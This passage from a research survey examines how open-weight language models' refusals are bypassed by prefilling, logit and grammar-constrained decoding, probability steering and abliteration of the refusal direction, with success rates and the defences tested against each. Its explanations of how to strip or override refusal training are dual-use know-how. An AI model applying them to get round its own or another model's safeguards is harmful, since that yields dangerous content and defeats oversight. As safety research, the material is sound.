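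This resistance disappeared when the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer. At least one strategy then worked on every request for the larger model and on 99.4% of requests for the smaller one. Skipping the reasoning explains part of this result. Even without a prefill, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers within 115 tries on 29.6% of requests when its reasoning was empty, compared with 0.6% when it reasoned normally. The model apparently does much of its checking while reasoning, so an attacker who controls decoding can bypass that checking by leaving the reasoning empty.

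Without a prefill, skipping the reasoning had the opposite effect in several other models. The any-of-115 rate fell from 83.2% to 14.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 65.9% to 8.9% for Qwen3-32B. The judges read the reasoning as well as the final answer, and these models often put harmful material in their reasoning. A reasoning stage is therefore not a safeguard in itself, and it helped GPT-OSS because that model used it to recognise and reject harmful requests.

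Skipping the reasoning also didn't work on every model. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next largely ignored the marker meant to end their reasoning.

Prefills designed for a particular model did better. The researchers looked at how GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about borderline requests outside the test set, then wrote a prefill in the same style. It succeeded on 92.2% of the ClearHarm requests, about as often as the best general strategy did when the reasoning was skipped. A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy, and on 83.8% when the researchers also ended the reasoning early. They did little prompt engineering, so higher success rates are probably possible. Both models resisted the general strategies partly because those prefills didn't look like the models' own reasoning.

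*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) studies the same question in newer models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its two starting hypotheses are that reasoning helps a model recover when an attacker prefills only the final answer, and that injected reasoning makes the model more vulnerable. The FAR.AI results show why both are plausible, since a model can catch a harmful request while reasoning but can also carry the attacker's text from its reasoning into its answer.

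### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models. Successful attacks usually produced harmful content in the reasoning, but the model often still refused in its final answer. This is probably because the attacker had not written the start of the final answer, so the model could begin it with the refusal it learned in training.

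The study counts these cases as successful attacks. By the time the model refuses, its reasoning already contains the harmful text, which anyone running an open-weight model can read. This text was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code.

Other researchers score only the final answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels each response as a refusal or as compliance without judging the reasoning before it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) defends this choice, arguing that a model may need to explore a harmful interpretation to resolve an ambiguous request. On this view, harmful reasoning does no damage if the final answer is safe. That is reasonable for a hosted service that hides the reasoning from its users, but not when someone runs the model themselves and sees every token.

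The same paper also gives a reason to worry about harmful reasoning on a hosted service. In a test on 1,000 harmful prompts, most frontier models seldom reasoned harmfully, but when they did, their final answers tended to be less safe too. This may differ from the refusals that followed prefilled reasoning in the FAR.AI study because a prefill can push a model into harmful reasoning even when it would otherwise have refused. A model that reasons harmfully on its own has already failed to recognise or reject the request.

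The scoring rule greatly affects the results for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most robust model in the table. The model's best-strategy rate was 87.7% under GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which rates how much an answer helps, and 97.2% under Qwen3Guard, which gives a yes-or-no verdict. The rate fell to 32.4% when both judges had to flag the same answer, so they often flagged different answers.

Late refusals are probably one cause. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was instructed to count harmful information even if a refusal follows, but Qwen3Guard was not. In one published example, the model listed practical details of a chemical attack in its reasoning and then refused. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored the response 4 out of 5, while Qwen3Guard labelled it safe. The 32.4% is therefore probably too low for an attacker who can read the reasoning.

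Requiring both judges to agree protects against false alarms. On ordinary requests without prefilling, Qwen3Guard alone flagged at least one of GPT-OSS-120B's 115 responses for 46.9% of the requests, while the two judges agreed on a harmful response for only 0.6%. A test of reasoning models needs to keep both the reasoning and the final answer so that each can be scored separately. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, keeps the two together. In one of its examples, Qwen3-8B works out in its reasoning how to evade a drug test and then refuses to explain it.

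### What the attacker gets

A harmful answer is less useful if the prefill also makes the model less capable. To test for this, Struppek and colleagues wrote prefills of the same types for harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They then compared the model's accuracy with and without the prefills.

GPT-OSS-120B became much less accurate when the prefill replaced its reasoning. It normally solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 problems, and nearly all the strategies lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three most effective attacks lowered it by 17, 34 and 38 points. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by an average of 14.8 points. The prefill designed for the model, which left it with some reasoning, lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. Most of the loss therefore seems to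 come from skipping the reasoning, not from prefilling itself.

Results from the two Qwen3-Next models support this reading. Both models kept their normal reasoning or answering style under prefilling, and most strategies had little effect on their MATH-500 scores. The larger losses came mainly from strategies that disrupted the text, which were also poor attacks.

Mathematics problems may also overstate how much answer quality an attacker loses when the model doesn't reason first. Many harmful requests are for facts that the model learned in training, and it can often state these without a long calculation. Without reasoning, the quality of answers would fall more on requests that require planning or careful technical work.

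Abliterated models are a useful comparison because they need no prefill. With five tries per request, the abliterated version of Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, compared with 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Prefilling had similar any-strategy rates of 75.4%, 97.2% and 100%, but with 115 tries per request.

Whether prefilling or abliteration produced more detailed answers depended on the model. For each request, the researchers took the most helpful answer from each method, favoring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 judge which was more detailed. For GPT-OSS-120B, it chose the prefilled answer 86.9% of the time. For Qwen3-Next, it chose the abliterated model's answer 85.8% of the time in the Instruct version and 92.2% in the Thinking version. A prefill designed for the Thinking version raised prefilling's share of wins to 28.5%.

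The Qwen3-Next result is more striking because the prefilled answers came from a larger pool of attempts and still lost. For GPT-OSS-120B, the larger pool may explain some of the prefilled answers' advantage, and abliteration may also have damaged the model. In both cases the judge compared detail, not accuracy, so a longer answer with more mistakes could win.

### Limits and later tests

The researchers inspected some of the answers and found that the automated judges made mistakes in both directions, which didn't seem to change the overall pattern. They expect most of the unchecked harmful answers to be correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. This assumption is weakest where the prefill has removed the model's reasoning.

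The requests were also mostly general questions that need little reasoning. The study shows that the model's refusal would be a poor barrier to someone who tried to use prefilling to make it solve a specialised chemistry problem or carry out a long attack on a computer network, but it doesn't show that the model would succeed at either task.

Later work has mainly used prefilling to test defences, so there is no second study on the same scale. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) prefilled five models with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer. Before any additional training, the attack success rate averaged 49.6% across models and prefill lengths. This is close to the FAR.AI average of 47.1% for prefills that agree and name the request. However, the models, requests and judges differed, and some of the models date from 2024.

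*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adopted the FAR.AI strategies directly and wrote 23 prefills for each ClearHarm request. Its measure is the increase in compliance that the prefill causes:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

Subtracting the rate of harmful answers without a prefill from the rate with one isolates the effect of the prefill, but the difference can make an unsafe model look robust unless both rates are shown. In the FAR.AI study, 115 tries without a prefill obtained harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 93.3% of the requests, and prefilling raised this to 98.3%, an increase of only 5 points. The increase was 96 points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-2507 Instruct model, even though that model refused far more reliably without a prefill.

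### Can a model tell that someone else began its answer?

A model that recognised a prefill could stop, or at least warn a user or a monitoring system afterwards. It might use its internal signal of harm, which Kwon found to be strong in models complying with a prefilled request. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on a defence against prefilling, likewise reports that the internal signal for refusal fades over the prefill much faster than the signal for harmfulness, and that refusal recovers more strongly when an attack fails.

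In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether models could report afterwards that their answers had been prefilled. They prefilled the answers of ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to 1,085 harmful prompts, then asked each model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed to have meant the answer 25.3% of the time on average.

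That average doesn't mean that models detected the other 75% of prefills, since a model might disown an answer for some other reason. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate at which models claimed prefilled answers from the rate at which they claimed answers they had written without interference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefill})$$

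Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 points. It claimed about 87% of its own answers and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had gaps close to zero or negative.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had. So a model that said it hadn't intended an answer when asked one question would deny that anyone had tampered with it when asked another.

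Much of the apparent recognition seems to be a late form of refusal. When models disowned an answer, Llama models most often cited their policies and Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols, while Qwen models mostly said only that they hadn't intended it. With a harmless prefill unrelated to the request, the gap almost disappeared in the Qwen models, so they were reacting to harmful content and not to the insertion itself. The gap remained in the Gemma models, which suggests they were also reacting to something else.

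Removing the refusal direction from the weights brought the gap to within 6 points of zero in all six models tested. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in several models, so the refusal direction isn't the only part of the model involved. But the result supports the view that these models disown harmful answers largely because they would normally refuse to give them.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless preferences, such as whether a model favours independent or big-budget games, to separate recognition from refusal. They inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects, then measured detection (whether the model said, when asked, that someone had inserted the text) and resistance (whether it returned to its usual preference).

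Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged text it had written itself. With the strongest prompting tested, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. A direct question under favourable conditions can therefore reveal an ability that a simple test would miss.

However, detecting the inserted text didn't reliably lead models to resist it. Across the models tested, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in another 12%. A mismatch in style mostly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mostly affected resistance.

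Some of the detection relied on superficial clues. In transcripts of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 used hidden formatting tags as evidence that a message came from elsewhere, and removing the tags changed the results. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding work. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations in which they had replaced one of the assistant's earlier messages. Only these two Claude models ever mentioned the replacement without being asked.

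This is also a problem for tests that use prefilling. A model may refuse because the opening looks artificial, and the refusal would then be counted as a success of its refusal training, even though the model would comply after a more natural opening. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring both detection and resistance whenever an evaluation depends on prefilled text.

Training models to disown prefilled answers has not solved the problem so far. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train nine models to answer the question about intention correctly. The gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to comply with a prefill, by as much as 28.6 points in Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happened because a model uses the same weights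 to continue an answer and to comment on it later, so training the model to comment differently also changed how it continued answers.

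## What happens when token choice is altered throughout the answer?

A model can still stop and refuse after a prefill, as GPT-OSS-120B usually did when the prefill was at the start of its reasoning. Logit manipulation can continue until the last token, so it can block both early and late refusals.

Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, define a logit manipulation attack as a function $A$ that replaces the model's logits at each step:

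$$z'_t = A(z_t, y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $z_t$ stands for all the logits at step $t$. Prefilling is the case where $A$ acts only on the first few tokens.

If a prefilled model had a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse at the start of each new sentence, it would refuse about 64% of the time over a 20-sentence answer. Subtracting 5 from the logits of the tokens that begin a refusal would lower the chance to about 0.035% per sentence and about 0.7% over the whole answer. Rachidy and colleagues therefore argue that training a model to recover after a harmful start is not enough, and propose training it to give a harmless answer on a related subject instead.

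Some evidence suggests that intervening throughout the answer works better than prefilling. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compared prefilling with a method that intervenes whenever the model shows signs of refusing. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the average of two success measures was 49.5 with prefilling and 68.5 with the other method. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers score success, since one measure rose from 28 to 64 and the other only from 71 to 73.

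### How large a shift reverses a refusal?

Suppose the first token of an answer can only be a refusal or an agreement, and the model refuses with probability $p$. The refusal's logit then leads the other by a margin of

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a refusal probability of 99.9%, the margin is $\ln 999$, or about 6.9 logits. If someone shifts the difference between the two logits by $s$ towards agreement, the probability of refusal becomes

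$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-s)}}$$

The probability of refusal is about 87% after a shift of 5, about 50% after a shift of 6.9, and about 4% after a shift of 10. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses until the shift exceeds the margin of about 6.9, and then always agrees.

A 100% refusal rate under normal decoding doesn't show how large the margin is. Greedy decoding produces that rate whether the margin is 0.1 or 20. Sampling gives a little more information. If a model refuses all 330 HEx-PHI requests with one sampled answer each, and every request has the same margin, a tester can be 95% confident that the margin is at least 4.7. Showing a margin of at least 10 this way would take about 66,000 sampled answers, all of them refusals, and each additional logit of margin multiplies that number by about 2.7. Anyone who can see the logits can read the margin from a single computation.

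Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the margin between refusal and agreement in three small models on the 520 AdvBench requests. At the first position of the answer, they took the highest logit among tokens on a list of refusal openings and subtracted the highest logit among tokens on a list of agreeing openings.

| Model | Median margin, base version | Median margin, chat version |
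|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

With greedy decoding, all three chat models opened with a listed refusal token on 92% to 99% of the requests, although their margins were very different. If there were only two options, a margin of 1.5 would mean odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of refusing, and a margin of 14.8 would mean about 2.7 million to 1. A large margin helps against small shifts, but it can't stop an attacker who can add any number to a logit.

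The margin at the first token also poorly predicts some models' later behaviour. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) tested how well it predicted refusal in four models, using 100 prompts for each. It measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger margin than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper concludes that the margin predicts the first token well, but that the text that follows separately determines whether the answer is harmful.

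Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore tracked a similar margin at every step of the answer. They tested four open-weight models on 60 harmful requests, using three input-side jailbreaks that left the decoding unchanged. In one example, Mistral received the same request through two different attacks. The margin began to favor refusal at the fifth token in the attack that failed, but only at the 42nd in the one that succeeded. A preference for refusal can thus appear well into a harmful answer, too late to prevent it.

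Across all the attacks, 40.0% of failed attempts showed the model leaning towards agreement before the answer began but towards refusal, on average, during it. The same shift occurred in 7.7% of successful attempts. Penalising refusal words throughout the answer could prevent this shift. Park and colleagues also used the model's lean as a defence, stopping an answer when the model leaned towards refusal tokens early on. This reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping answers to any plain harmless requests, but it had no effect on one of the three jailbreaks.

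### Ways of altering token choice

Changing the temperature is the mildest of these interventions because it doesn't change how the tokens rank. It divides every margin by $T$. At a temperature of 2, a margin of 6.9 falls to about 3.5, and the probability of agreement rises from 0.1% to about 3.1%. No temperature can make agreement more likely than refusal. But over 100 draws, the chance of at least one agreeing opening rises from about 10% to about 96%, so sampling settings matter most to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

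*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced attacks that change only the decoding method. Yi and colleagues report that these attacks had considerable success across 11 models, all now old. When Zhao and colleagues used this approach on Llama-2-70B-Chat, the best temperature gave a success rate of 80.3% on AdvBench. But GPT-4 gave the answers an average harmfulness score of only 1.75, compared with 1.00 for the model without an attack, so many of the counted successes probably contained little harmful material. Zhao and colleagues also note that the original attack did not succeed when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, stayed in place.

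Penalties on refusal words change how tokens rank as well as their probabilities. They make the wordings the attacker lists unlikely throughout the answer, but the model can still decline in other words or write something harmless. Scoring such an attack by looking for refusal phrases is misleading, because the penalties suppress those phrases whether or not the answer is harmful.

Forced decoding gives the attacker tighter control. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) forced the model to begin by agreeing, then replaced negative words wherever it was about to use them. They tested four models from 2023, each with 6 or 7 billion parameters. On a community-made variant of Llama 2, forcing "Sure, here is" produced answers that another language model judged harmful for 68.7% of AdvBench requests. Forcing only "Sure" produced 33.3%, though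 a count based on negative words would have given 79.4%.

A second model's probabilities can also steer the first. Zhao and colleagues used the difference between a small unsafe model and its safe counterpart to shift a larger model's token probabilities towards harmful answers. They tested five open-weight models from three organisations and report success rates above 99% on AdvBench and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions. The AdvBench results were as follows:

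| Model | Without an attack | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% |

Only the two Llama models refused reliably without steering, so they provide most of the evidence that steering defeats refusal training. The other three already answered most of the requests. All five models date from 2023, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

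For comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite a 33% success rate for forcing Llama 2 to begin with "Sure". This matches Zhang, Guo and colleagues' result for the community-made variant, not the Llama 2 chat models that Zhao and colleagues attacked. Forcing the same word had success rates between 56% and 85% on the other three models in Zhang, Guo and colleagues' study. The gap between 33% and 99% therefore exaggerates how much better steering is than forcing an opening.

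Steering acts at every step but has most of its effect early in the answer. As the answer goes on, the two small models' predictions converge, and the large model's own predictions increasingly determine the text. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as an automated variant of prefilling.

### A grammar that leaves no room for a refusal

Some changes to decoding have an ordinary purpose. Developers often need output that another program can read, so they supply a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Under grammar-constrained decoding, the software checks at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero. If $V_G$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

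$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_G} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a model gives a refusal in English a probability of 99.9%, a harmful program 0.08% and a harmless program 0.02%. A grammar that allows only code removes the refusal and rescales the other two probabilities, which raises the harmful program to 80%. It would still reach 80% if the refusal had started at 99.9999%, as long as the harmful program was four times as likely as the harmless one. The refusal's original probability no longer matters because the model can only choose between harmful and harmless code.

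Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that an ordinary Python grammar was enough to produce this effect. They attribute it to standard refusal training, which teaches models to decline in natural language and gives them little practice at declining in code. The grammar rules out the sentences the model has learned to decline with, though the model could still decline by writing a program that does nothing.

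They tested ten models on 502 requests for malicious code from two benchmarks. Four Qwen2.5 models, two of them specialised for code, and Llama 3 8B ran locally. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 ran through commercial APIs. The researchers used a language model to judge both the attack success rate and a stricter "malicious rate", the share of requests for which the code did what was requested.

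| Models and measure | Normal decoding | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Local models, attack success rate | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Local models, malicious rate | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| API models, attack success rate | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| API models, malicious rate | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The results for the API models are more informative, because the local models already complied with more than half of the requests. The API results also show that a customer can alter decoding throughout an answer without having the weights. On RMCBench, one of the two benchmarks, the grammar raised the attack success rate from 20.3% to 85.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 32.1% to 55.5% for GPT-5. On the same benchmark, the rate for Llama 3 8B rose by only 3 points.

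GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to the grammar with a statement that does nothing, which helps explain their lower rates. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude that statement, GPT-5's rate on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. If a safe response always has the same form, an attacker who knows that form can easily exclude it.

As a remedy, Zhang, Lu and Li propose teaching a model to write harmless code when it can't refuse in words. They used DPO with pairs that rank a refusal in words above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. They took the harmless code from ordinary programs unrelated to the request, and gave each of 2,000 harmful prompts five different examples so that the model wouldn't learn one fixed response. They also included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks in the training to preserve the model's usefulness.

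This worked much better than standard DPO, in which the preferred answer was always a refusal in words. The table gives the average attack success rate under the Python grammar:

| Model | Original | Refusals only | With harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on refusals alone reduced the attack's success rate from 28.4% to 5.4% when no grammar constrained the output, but barely changed it when one did. An ordinary test, which uses no grammar, would have made the training look successful.

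The remedy lowered the share of ordinary coding problems that Llama 3 8B solved on the first try from 53.7% to 46.9%. Training on refusals alone lowered it slightly more, so the harmless code probably didn't cause the drop. After the remedy, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests when no grammar constrained its output, a higher rate than with a grammar.

The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, in which another model read each response and revised the grammar to exclude the harmless code, for up to ten rounds. Success rates stayed between 4% and 13%. However, they scored only the response from the final round, so an attacker who kept the most harmful response from any round might have done better. The result also doesn't show that the training would hold if an attacker added a prefill or steered the model towards harmful code.

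### Who supplied the harmful content?

If an attacker forces every token, the attacker writes the whole answer, so any model would fail the test, even one that knew nothing about the subject. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledged this limit and forced tokens only at a few key positions, since otherwise they would "basically write the entire malicious answer ourselves". They also assumed the attacker had no expert knowledge of the subject.

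The simplest way to separate the two contributions is to count the tokens the attacker supplied and score only the rest. This works for a prefill but not for steering, where the attacker influences every token without fully determining any of them. A more general measure is how far the intervention moved the model's probabilities, in bits:

$$B = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's own distribution at step $t$, $q_t$ is the distribution after the intervention, and the logarithm in the KL divergence has base 2. For a forced token $x$, the term is $-\log_2 p_t(x)$. Forcing a token with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10 bits, while forcing one with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, because the model would probably have picked it anyway. If a grammar allows tokens whose total probability is $Z$, the term is $-\log_2 Z$, so removing a refusal with a probability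 of 99.9% also takes about 10 bits. These 10 bits are the margin of 6.9 logits in different units.

These bits measure how hard the attacker pushed the model, not how much the attacker knew. The same opening used for every request pushes the model but contains no information about any one of them. If an attacker chooses the best of 115 fixed openings for each request, the choice adds at most 6.8 bits of information about that request. A 300-token answer averaging 2 bits per token contains about 600 bits, so nearly all of its specific content must come from the model. The prefills in the FAR.AI study could contain more than 6.8 bits of information about a request, because another model wrote them for each request.

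Even a count of request-specific bits can be misleading, because a few words may contain the one fact that was hard to find. As a control, a tester can give the attacker's text to a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. If that model's answers are equally useful, the attacker probably supplied the key information.

The natural control for steering is the small unsafe model on its own. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, it gave harmful answers to 96.5% of the AdvBench requests, close to the 99.2% from the steered 70-billion-parameter model. The success rate therefore shows that the large model's refusals failed, but not that the attacker gained much from using it. The harmfulness scores, 3.47 for the small model and 4.07 for the steered large one, are better evidence of a gain. The steered model's wording also differed considerably from the small model's, so it wasn't simply copying.

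A standard Python grammar is the same for every request, so any malicious function in the code must come from the request and the model. An attacker can also write a grammar for one specific request. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) describes attacks that put the harmful intent in the grammar, sometimes as pieces that look harmless until the model assembles them. The model then completes an output that begins with structure the attacker imposed. The narrower the grammar, the more of the answer the attacker has written, and a grammar that allows only one text is the same as forcing every token.

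## What do attacks on activations and weights add?

Decoding-side attacks change the text the model continues from or the way software picks its tokens. An attacker who has the weights can also change the computation that produces a refusal. They then don't have to write the opening of the answer or interfere with the choice of each token, because the edited model rarely refuses.

### The refusal direction

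For each token, a model keeps a list of up to several thousand numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this list the residual stream and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in that space correspond to concepts, and the model's activations extend further along such a direction when the concept is present.

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and average the activations for each set. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the estimate:

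$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Removing the direction from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

In two dimensions, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The edit removes the component of $h$ along $\hat r$ and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

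In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing this one direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. The second effect matters because removal alone might have worked simply by damaging the model. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending models against this attack, reports that the 2024 experiments covered 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

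Abliteration makes the same change permanent. Each layer writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, and replacing each such matrix $W$ with

$$W' = (I - \hat r \hat r^{\top})\,W$$

prevents the layers from writing anything along $\hat r$. The edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, only the two sets of requests. Open-source tools automate it, and Brugere and colleagues put the number of community models associated with one such tool at more than 5,000.

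The edit usually does little damage. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report that most benchmark scores barely change. The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Removing the direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on that test from 61.1 to 52.8. The researchers then searched for a better direction, penalizing changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Removing that one lowered the score only to 56.7, so some of the earlier drop came from a cruder estimate of the direction. In the FAR.AI study, whether abliteration or prefilling gave more detailed harmful answers depended on the model.

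### More than one direction

Later work found that one direction is too simple a picture. Wollschläger and colleagues studied models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe each region as a cone, made up of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ basis directions $b_i$, with at least one $\lambda_i$ above zero. Adding any direction in the cone makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes the model answer.

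Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, since removing one in an early layer may change how strongly later layers express the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are unaffected by removing the others. They found several, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety or content policy and those given when a request was too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though the safety-related ones were closest to each other. Steering a model along any of them still gave nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this similarity to a core set of features shared by all refusals, with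 other features shaping the style of each kind.

Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. According to *Minionese*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for each and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Kwon found the same pattern under prefilling. An attacker can therefore break the link between recognising harm and refusing without having to hide the harm from the model.

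In tests by Brugere and colleagues, an attack's success depended more on searching for the most effective edit than on how many refusal directions it removed. They attacked eight undefended models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and used a classifier to score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The average score was 0.455 when the attack removed one direction and 0.418 when it removed several. It was 0.820 when an automated tool searched for the most effective edit.

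### Testing defences built for a different attack

Fine-tuning on harmful examples is the best-known way to undo refusal training, and several defences try to make models resist it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two of these defences, TAR and SEAM, against attacks that don't use fine-tuning.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during the defender's training and measures how harmful the model has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still prefer refusals after such an attack.

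SEAM trains a model so that weight changes that make harmful answers more likely also make ordinary answers worse. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples should therefore damage its general abilities.

Kuo and colleagues tested three attacks on both: abliteration, one fixed prefill (a generic phrase of agreement), and the two combined. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored by HarmBench's classifier. BeaverTails is another collection of harmful requests.

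| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
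| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. On AdvBench, the attack's success rate was within a percentage point of its rate against the undefended model, although SEAM refused every request without the attack. TAR resisted the attack better on AdvBench and BeaverTails, but on HarmBench it gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests even without an attack, compared with 7% for the undefended model.

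Part of TAR's resistance may come from general damage to the model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the undefended model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model only 47.4%. Abliteration had little effect on MMLU scores, lowering the undefended model's by one point and raising TAR's by one.

The success rates for prefilling are low mostly because of the prefill used. Generic agreement was one of the weakest prefills in the FAR.AI study, and Bach and colleagues had far more success against Llama-3.1-8B with a sentence written for each request, though they scored the answers differently.

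Prefilling mattered more in smaller models. In a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling the same phrase raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 1% to 34%. Abliteration alone raised it to 16%, and using both raised it to 63%. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, the success rate was 41% with abliteration alone and 80% with both. Testing only abliteration would have made both models look much safer than they were.

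### How the attack budget changes the result

The comparison between prefilling and abliteration is also uneven because the prefill had one attempt per request, while abliteration had 96. Kuo and colleagues varied which layer they edited and how strongly, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 96 configurations produced a harmful answer. They then measured how much of that success a smaller budget would achieve. These are the results for SEAM on BeaverTails:

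| Configurations tried | Chosen at random | Chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 58% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 20 | 39% | 72% |
| All 96 | 73% | 73% |

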